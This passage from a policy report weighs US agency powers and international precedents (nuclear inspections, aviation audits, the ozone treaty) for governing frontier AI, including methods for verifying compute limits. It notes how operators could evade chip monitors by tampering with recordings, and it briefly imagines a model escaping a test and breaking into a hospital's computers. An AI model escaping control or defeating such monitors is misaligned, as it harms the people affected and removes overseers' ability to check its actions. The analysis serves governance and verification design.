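| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks | A bank with poor control over a supplier | Order the bank to fix or suspend the service |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Customers losing money because of false answers | Make the bank repay them, and fine it |
| FTC | The software company's promises, and its treatment of teenagers | Sue the software company, but not the bank |
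| Labor Department | 400 lost jobs | Fund retraining through the states |
| State unemployment office | 400 claims for benefit | Pay them |
| CAISSI | The underlying model, if its developer submits it | Test it for security risks |

Existing agencies would deal well with the false answers. Two of them could act the day they found out, under laws that apply whether a machine or a clerk gives the answer.

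The teenagers have less protection. The federal law on children's online privacy covers only children under 13, and the FTC cannot sue a bank. The FTC could argue that the software company had treated teenagers unfairly, but it would have to build that case from scratch.

Nobody has the power to question the dismissals, because they are legal. The bank must give the usual 60 days' notice, but only the workers or local officials can enforce that, by suing. If the same people had worked at ten sites with 40 staff each, the bank would not have had to give federal notice. The data hub that the US Department of Labor is planning might eventually record the job losses.

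The supplier's role is the easiest part to miss. Suppose it serves 12 banks, each with two million calls a year, and gives one caller in 500 the wrong deadline. Each bank would mislead 4,000 callers a year, which its examiners might treat as its own isolated problem, but the total across all 12 would be 48,000. If the supplier also served insurers and telephone companies, complaints would also go to state insurance regulators and the Federal Communications Commission.

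The agencies might also make conflicting demands. Bank examiners would want the bank to keep a record of every conversation so they could check the answers, while officials worried about teenagers would want it to store as little as possible. The bank could easily meet either demand, but someone would have to tell it how to handle both.

| Form of body | What it would change | What would remain |
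|---|---|---|
| Merged department | One team could investigate the bank and the supplier | Years of reorganisation, and states would still pay benefits |
| Small office with budget power | It could make agencies share complaints about the supplier, fund a count of lost jobs and settle the dispute over records | It could not fine the bank or change the age limit |
| Council | Agency heads could agree on joint rules for suppliers | Any of them could drag their feet |
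| Temporary commission | It could recommend protection for teenagers and earlier notice of job losses | This bank's customers would get no help |

None of the four would save the 400 jobs. Only a law could, by taxing the AI service, reserving some of the work for people or requiring the bank to keep a line answered by human staff.

### How the two approaches compare

The call-centre case mostly supports Etzioni's argument that regulators should use the powers they have. Bank examiners know how disputed payments work and have a right to see the bank's records. A new AI office would need to hire or borrow such people. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* makes the related point that AI is not a single subject. A false answer about a bank payment and a model that helps to design a virus have little in common apart from the technology.

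But an agency's powers help only if it uses them. The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to dismiss most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff, and the bureau cannot answer complaints without staff. A central office could point out when an agency stops using its powers, but it would probably keep quiet if it reported to the same president.

Political control is the most serious risk of a central body, and the United States has already experienced some of it. In June, officials used their export-control power against Anthropic's models. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls that power a "kill switch" and warns that if officials keep it without restrictions, they will ignore whatever framework Congress passes. ABC News reports that critics of CAISSI's new ties to the White House fear officials could soften its findings to suit the technology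 industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money, which could happen even if officials do soften its findings.

Industry could also capture a central body, because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them. Schmidt's commission included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In 2024 AI companies asked Congress to authorise CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in law. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) objected that Congress had never authorised the institute and that the industry would control it. Existing agencies can be captured too, and the Comptroller's office is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. But if companies captured one bank regulator, the FTC could still sue their suppliers, whereas a single AI regulator would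 leave no other agency to step in.

On this evidence, the case for a merged department is weak, and the best choice is a small office created by Congress, with a say over what agencies spend on AI and a duty to publish its findings. The existing agencies would keep their inspectors and their power to punish. Creating the office would take longer than simply directing those agencies to act, but they could act in the meantime.

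That judgment rests on one hypothetical bank and a handful of precedents, none of which involves a technology that changes as fast as AI. GAO could test it by taking a few hundred serious AI complaints from one year and tracing where each got stuck. If agencies did not know what others had seen, a council that shared files would be enough. If they knew but would not spend money or give way to one another, an office with budget power would make more sense. If several teams repeatedly inspected the same company, that would be a reason to merge those teams, but hardly a reason to merge whole agencies. And if most complaints got stuck because no law applied, Congress would need to write one, perhaps with a commission's help, before deciding who should coordinate.

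The Super Intelligence Force will provide an earlier test. Its report is due in February, and by summer it should be clear whether the report has led agencies to move any staff or money. If it has, Congress may not need to give a coordinator control over budgets. If not, Clayton will be in roughly the same position as Ridge in the spring of 2002, when he was coordinating agencies without control over their budgets.

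## What nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaty could lend to an AI body

Even a strong national AI office in Washington could not inspect a data centre in another country or stop someone abroad from releasing a dangerous model. Gates wants an international body to handle such risks. He names nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone agreements as precedents, but does not say which parts he would copy. The three systems work very differently, and each has decades of results to judge it by.

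### Nuclear inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, count, weigh and measure the material, and leave seals and cameras behind.
3. They calculate how much material should be there and compare it with what they found.
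4. If the state can't explain a gap or refuses access, the agency's board can find it in breach and report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Inspectors compare any gap between the material a plant should have and what they find with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the explosive isotope in highly enriched uranium. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80, it should have 520. If inspectors find 511, the missing nine are enough for a bomb. The gap could also be a measuring error, since an error of 2 per cent would be more than ten kilograms. The agency also sets a "detection time", the longest it is willing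 to let a diversion go unnoticed. For material that could go straight into a weapon, this is about a month.

In 2024 the IAEA applied its safeguards system to 190 states, and its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to the agency. It could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, including any undeclared material, for only 75 of those states. The number was still 75 for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

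South Africa is the best example of successful nuclear inspections. It had secretly built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted to the weapons in 1993. Inspectors then had to establish that nothing was missing from its declaration, which is much harder than checking the items on a list. They visited the abandoned facilities and reviewed old records, and in September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the country could have produced matched what it had declared. The inspections worked because the government wanted to prove its declaration was complete and opened its sites and files.

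Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed its inspections while working on a bomb at sites it had not declared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts how the 1991 Gulf War exposed this weakness. Governments later agreed on an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from PNNL, an American national laboratory, traces the protocol to experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea.

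Inspectors in North Korea found signs of undeclared plutonium, but the country still went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 it also refused a formal special inspection, according to the IAEA. In March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the breach on 1 April. In May the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, for a resolution that called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, according to the United Nations.

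Inspectors can also lose track of material they once knew about. After the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the agency that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). A year after the attacks, the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026).

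### Aviation rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Each government licenses its own airlines and pilots, and under the Chicago Convention of 1944 other governments must accept those licences if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a way of getting faults fixed. ICAO publishes the scores, which average only about 70 per cent worldwide. When auditors find a serious danger that a government is not correcting, ICAO warns the other members.

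Those members impose the penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign governments, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. The European Union keeps a list of banned airlines, which had 169 names in June 2025. After Thailand did poorly in an ICAO audit in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines within weeks, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until 2025.

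Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, compared with one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Better engines, navigation and training explain much of the improvement, so nobody can say how much the rules contributed.

Mutual acceptance also spreads one regulator's mistakes to others. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did.

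### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It has 198 parties. Four parts of the treaty could matter for AI.

- **A schedule.** Rich countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, then brought forward a complete phase-out to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.
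- **Trade limits.** From 1990 members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing customers.
- **Expert panels.** Scientists and engineers report regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes are ready.
- **A fund.** Rich countries have paid in more than $4 billion to help factories in poorer ones change their equipment.

Members can also tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the new limit binds all of them without new ratification. Few treaties allow this. This rule let governments start with modest cuts and go further as the science became clearer and substitutes got cheaper.

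Members of the ozone treaty have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it lists. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The ozone treaty has no international inspectors like the IAEA's, but scientists can check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere, even if a country refuses to cooperate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

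### What would carry over

An AI body could borrow declarations and inspections from the nuclear system. Countries would list their large data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would check that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run. But the nuclear system is a poor precedent for inspecting the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Both are among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which let the IAEA into selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and both can veto any Security Council action against themselves.

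An AI body could borrow certification from aviation. A national regulator would certify a developer after checking how it tests and protects its models, and an international body would audit the regulator. Other member countries could then keep uncertified models off their markets without a UN vote. A developer with most of its customers abroad would have a strong reason to comply. The 737 MAX shows the danger of every country relying on one country's certificate, especially if the developer does most of its own testing.

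An AI body could borrow phased limits with shared benefits from the ozone treaty. Members might cap the computing power for AI research, as Lifland suggests, and tighten or relax the cap after each report by an expert panel. They would sell advanced chips only to one another, and a fund would pay for medical or farming AI in countries that gave up building their own frontier models. The trade limit could be more effective than the one on CFCs, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

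The ozone treaty is a weaker precedent for AI in one respect, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and go on selling refrigerators. A company that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell, so a cap on AI would cost its industry more.

### The training run as a significant quantity

An AI inspectorate would need a measurable threshold, comparable to the 25 kilograms of uranium used in nuclear inspections. Most proposals count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this count is a stand-in for how dangerous a model is. An ideal agreement might restrict dangerous models directly, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to identify them.

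California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. One chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips.

That is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw about 29 megawatts, as much as some 24,000 American homes. The cooling equipment for such a building is large enough to show up in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite software by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of images and missed every one below. The test was too small to establish a precise detection limit, and intelligence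 agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

Records of chip sales help too. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect they could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. If those were as fast as the chips in the example, they would be enough for more than 30 such runs at once, though they are unlikely to all be in one country, let alone one building.

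Even at a declared site, monthly inspections might miss the same run entirely, because a data centre with 300,000 chips could finish it in less than ten days. Inspectors would have to monitor the site continuously.

The larger difficulty is that the quantity keeps shrinking. Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, at least roughly, but programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. If that rate continued, the example would change like this:

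| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 10 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1 megawatt |

After about a year, the run would be small enough that satellite detection starts to fail. After three years, it would fit in a building with the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. An agreement could lower its threshold every year, using something like the ozone treaty's voting rule, but inspectors would quickly have many more sites to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The upper figure is about the number of sites the IAEA covers now. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000.

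A count of training operations also misses some routes to a capable model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or give a model more computing time when someone uses it. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though those are small by frontier standards.

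The computing threshold would be most useful for catching the first developer to reach a new level of ability, because that developer needs the most computing. It would do much less to stop others from reaching the same level two or three years later. The delay might still justify a treaty if governments used it to strengthen their defences.

### How ready the inspection tools are

Researchers have worked out many ways to check compliance with an AI agreement but have tested few of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions. Did a developer produce its declared models and their outputs the way it said? Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties the rules require? Did the developer use any chips at known sites for undeclared work? Does it have any secret sites? The paper recommends several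 independent methods for each question, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

The table draws mainly on their assessment and on Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Undeclared equipment at a known site | Usable now | Inspectors cannot see what the chips are calculating |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Smaller sites look ordinary |
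| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of breach | Usable now | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Chip registers and location checks | Chips that go missing | Close to ready | Many existing chips have no known owner |
| Power sensors on chips | Hidden training at a known site | Tested on one chip | Operators might corrupt the reference recordings |
| Recorders on network cables | Undeclared results leaving a site | Designed | Someone must guard against other connections |
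| Meters inside chips | Total operations | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Old chips lack them |

The methods an inspectorate could use now involve people and buildings. Methods that would show what a chip is doing are mostly years away, and Ansari worries that they may arrive after China and others have learned to make advanced chips without TSMC or ASML. By his figures, meters inside chips would be common in five and a half to eight years, which is too late given how quickly training runs shrink in the table.

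Two designs from 2026 could work on chips already in use. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software trained on readings from permitted work flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted tasks, usually within about three seconds.

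It also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. At that rate, the 29,000 chips in the example would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day. The alarm came while the chip was idle, so the rate would probably be lower in a busy data centre, but inspectors would still need a way to combine the signals. More seriously, an operator could blind the system without setting off any alarm by tampering with the recordings of permitted work. The model on the test chip was also tiny compared with frontier models, which run on thousands of chips at once.

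*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. For everything that passes through, the device would send inspectors a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data itself. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, ask for the matching data and have a secure facility repeat the calculation. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handled.

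The operator could see everything the inspectors received, so it could make sure no trade secrets leaked. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. But the device would only make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables. It would not stop a state from running forbidden AI inside the building and using the results there. Repeating an AI calculation exactly is also still difficult.

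Governments could start with the narrower task of checking exported AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying verification methods on these chips, for which the United States already has rules to enforce, and rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively well established. An American exporter can make inspection a condition of sale. That would test the equipment but give little evidence of whether a rival government would accept inspectors at home.

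### Copies, open models and harmless-looking work

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so taking it leaves a gap in the inventory. Copying an AI model leaves the original where it was, so inspectors would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could check how well a developer guards its models, but they could not prove that no copy had left.

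The comparison is even weaker for open-weight models because the developer gives copies away, so an inspectorate would have to examine them before release. Aviation is a more useful guide here, since aircraft are certified before they carry passengers. Members could keep uncertified models off the hosting sites that Gates wants to regulate, much as they refuse to let unsafe airlines land. This ban would be easier to evade, though, because people can share a model without a hosting site.

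Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when only a few people use it. A criminal gang running one copy of a stolen model, for example, would use far fewer chips than their methods are designed to detect.

Inspectors also have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how arms inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could identify it with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods do not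 yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Gates's rule for models that can design molecules faces all these problems. In 2022 scientists at a small American drug company reported that they had changed software meant to avoid toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including known nerve agents. A power sensor or a satellite could not have distinguished the two uses, because the same computer was doing the same kind of work.

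Such models would not stand out by size either. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general threshold. On the earlier assumptions, reaching that threshold would take 29 chips running for 100 days, which would fit in four ordinary servers.

Biology also has no existing inspectorate that the rule could use. The treaty banning biological weapons has no system for monitoring compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale, as Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*.

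A version based on aviation looks more workable. Each country would license developers of the most capable biological models, test the models before release and require companies to monitor how customers use them. An international body would audit the national regulators, and member countries would keep unlicensed models off hosting sites and cloud services. These rules would not reach private copies, so the system also needs a check at the point where someone turns a design into a physical object. Someone who wants to make a virus usually has to order DNA or the equipment to synthesize it, and many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. Cankaya and colleagues observe that computing has far more harmless uses than DNA synthesis tools do, which makes those tools a better target for controls. Compulsory screening in every member country would catch some dangerous orders, regardless of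 which model produced the design.

### An international role on jobs

None of Gates's three models deals with employment, the first risk on his list. The ozone fund comes closest, since it pays factories to change their equipment, but it was never meant to support workers who lose their jobs.

The obvious comparison is the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, which has 187 member states. Each country sends four voting delegates to its annual conference, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. The delegates adopt conventions on subjects such as child labour and unemployment benefit, which bind only the countries that ratify them. Those countries report regularly, independent experts publish comments on their reports, and unions or employers can complain about a breach.

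The ILO cannot fine governments and relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on them. Its strongest measure is to call on members to review their dealings with an offender. It has done this very rarely, first in 2000 over forced labour in Myanmar.

International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions gain the most ratifications when few governments openly oppose their requirements. All 187 members have ratified the 1999 convention against the worst forms of child labour. A 1988 convention on protection against unemployment, which is much closer to Gates's concern, has eight ratifications. It commits governments to paying benefits, a decision most prefer to make for themselves. The ILO is also slow. Its members began negotiating standards for app-based work only in June 2025, about 15 years after Uber carried its first passengers.

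An international body could not do much about a clerk who loses her job to software in her own country. Her government controls benefits, training and her employer's taxes. But the body could help by getting countries to count AI job losses in the same way. The ILO already runs the conferences where government statisticians agree on the definition of unemployment. A common measure of hiring in exposed occupations would show whether young workers are being hired less everywhere or mainly in the United States.

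A fund like the ozone treaty's could help workers who lose their jobs because of a decision made abroad. The Philippines has about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of it for American companies. Gates expects rich countries to lose jobs first, but these jobs are among the easiest to automate. If an American bank replaced its Manila call centre with AI, an American token tax would raise nothing for the Philippines. The fund could share some of the American revenue with the workers affected. A levy of 1 per cent on $100 billion of AI sales would bring in $1 billion, or $2,000 each for 500,000 workers, which would be a useful sum in the Philippines, though well short of a year's pay.

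Human Reserved would also need a way to handle imports made by robots abroad. Members of an agreement could restrict them, but customs officers cannot tell whether a robot made a chair by inspecting it. The ozone treaty's members faced almost the same problem. They had stopped importing refrigerators that contained CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they considered doing the same for goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics. In 1993 they decided that restricting those goods was not feasible.

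## Would the United States, China and other countries join?

Gates thinks an international AI body will need some cooperation between the United States and China, Gizmodo reports. Most leading developers are in those two countries, so if either refused to sign a treaty, it would not cover many of the models it was meant to control. The American government opposes global governance of AI, and China has founded an AI organisation of its own. Even so, their presidents made several small agreements on AI in the autumn of 2026.

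### The American position

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international control of AI. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its AI Action Plan that July criticised international rules as burdensome and directed officials to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that write them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He repeated this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

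That same month the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel only writes reports, so a body with inspectors would presumably meet much stronger opposition, especially from a US president who had ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations in January.

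The Trump administration might be more open to Gates's proposal that countries monitor AI models that can design molecules than to a world AI organisation. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance. He gave few details and did not propose inspecting AI models themselves.

### China's organisation

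China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, six weeks before Gates's essay, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with its headquarters in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. None of those five has a leading developer of frontier models, and the United States did not join.

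Xi Jinping presented the new AI cooperation organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its founding agreement promises AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's reports mention no inspections, limits on models or penalties. China can supply cheap models and training, which may matter more to a country like Laos than whether the organisation has such controls.

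The organisation could add inspectors later, but an American company seems very unlikely to open its data centres to officials from a body based in Shanghai. China would probably also object to inspectors from a body based in Washington.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. AI was discussed only lightly in Beijing, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

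The White House announced that Xi's visit to Washington in September had produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for each country to tell the other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But the Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

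Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be close to the shared norms that Gates wants as a first step. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

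The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. Human involvement could mean that an officer studies each target or approves a hundred in a minute.

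The alert channel is also vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a duty officer in Washington would need to know whether that was serious enough to report and whether reporting it would amount to admitting an attack.

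These agreements are modest, and the rivalry continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump seems to object much more to giving an international body authority over American AI than to making deals with Xi. If so, the first rules on frontier models are more likely to come from a deal between the two presidents than from a UN conference. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

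### Why each country is tempted to race

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, explained why he had not signed the call for a pause. If people in America stopped, he said, people in China would not, and "it's very hard to verify whether people are doing it" (Fortune (2023) quotes the interview). A small table shows why this problem is hard to solve. Each country can hold back its most dangerous models or race ahead. The numbers are invented, higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first.

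| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

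**Verification** makes cheating less attractive. If inspectors catch a cheat eight times in ten, early enough for the other country to start racing too, the cheat gets 4 points two times in ten and 1 point the rest of the time, an average of 1.6. Restraint is worth 3. With these payoffs, inspectors need to catch more than a third of cheats to make restraint the better choice for a country that trusts the other to hold back.

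They cannot create that trust. A government that is sure the other will cheat still does slightly better by racing from the start. But a government can be quite suspicious and still do better by holding back. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, holding back is the better choice as long as there is more than a one in eight chance that the other country will hold back too. If they catch only half, that chance has to be more than one in two. The imperfect inspection tools described in the last section could therefore be good enough, provided they catch a secret training run before it succeeds.

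**Trade access** can be used to penalise a country that races alone. If other countries refused to sell it chips or buy its models, and it lost 2 points as a result, racing alone would be worth 2 points instead of 4. The United States already limits China's access to chips. Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. But a penalty that applies however China behaves gives it no reason to behave differently. To influence China's decisions on AI safety, Washington would have to offer better chips in return for inspections, which would be very unpopular in Congress. The offer would also lose value as China learned to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to make their own, though he thinks they are many years behind.

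**A shared scare** could make governments place less value on winning the AI race. Gates told Reuters that AI was like the aliens in films whose arrival brings the United States and China together, The Straits Times reported in September. If both governments believed that a dangerous model could escape the control of the country that built it, they might value winning at 2 points instead of 4. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 offers a precedent. Within five months, governments had adopted a treaty that required prompt warning of accidents that could affect other countries and listed what the warning must contain. The AI channel so far has no published equivalent.

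A scare about the rival would have the opposite effect. Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. If Washington thought that falling behind would leave it defenceless, it might value holding back alone at minus 3 instead of 0, and restraint would seem too risky. An AI disaster could produce either reaction, depending largely on whom the governments blamed.

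All this assumes that both governments would rather hold back together than race together. Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax in September, and someone who believes that might prefer that both countries race. Inspections would not give that person a reason to join. Gates therefore needs to change the president's estimate of the danger before discussing institutions with Washington.

The table also understates the prospects for some of the rules Gates wants. A country that releases a model able to design viruses gains very little over its rival, because a resulting outbreak could reach its own people. Gates's hope that China would follow an American restriction on such releases is therefore fairly reasonable.

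### Could an existing process grow into the body?

Governments have been discussing shared rules for AI for a decade. At a G7 meeting in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister and now its prime minister, proposed international principles to keep AI under human control. Puliafito (2026) argues in *Tutti i rinvii di un governo globale delle ia* that political and commercial interests have blocked every attempt at common governance since then. Several processes that came out of those attempts are still in place.

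| Process | Who takes part | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Reports each year on AI's risks and benefits, outside military uses | Any power to recommend policy or demand data |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Meets once a year to discuss governance | Binding decisions |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU, without China | Compares testing methods and runs joint tests | Legal powers over companies |
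| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Issue declarations and collect voluntary pledges | Permanent staff and enforcement |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China | Promotes cooperation and AI development | The United States, and any reported power to inspect |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchanges views and warnings | Published rules, and everyone else |

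The AI summits are the least likely to become the international body Gates proposes. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was about safety, and China signed its declaration. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies made safety pledges. The title of the 2025 Paris summit no longer included "safety", and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi was about AI's impact. A new host sets the agenda each time, so nobody has to follow up on the last host's promises.

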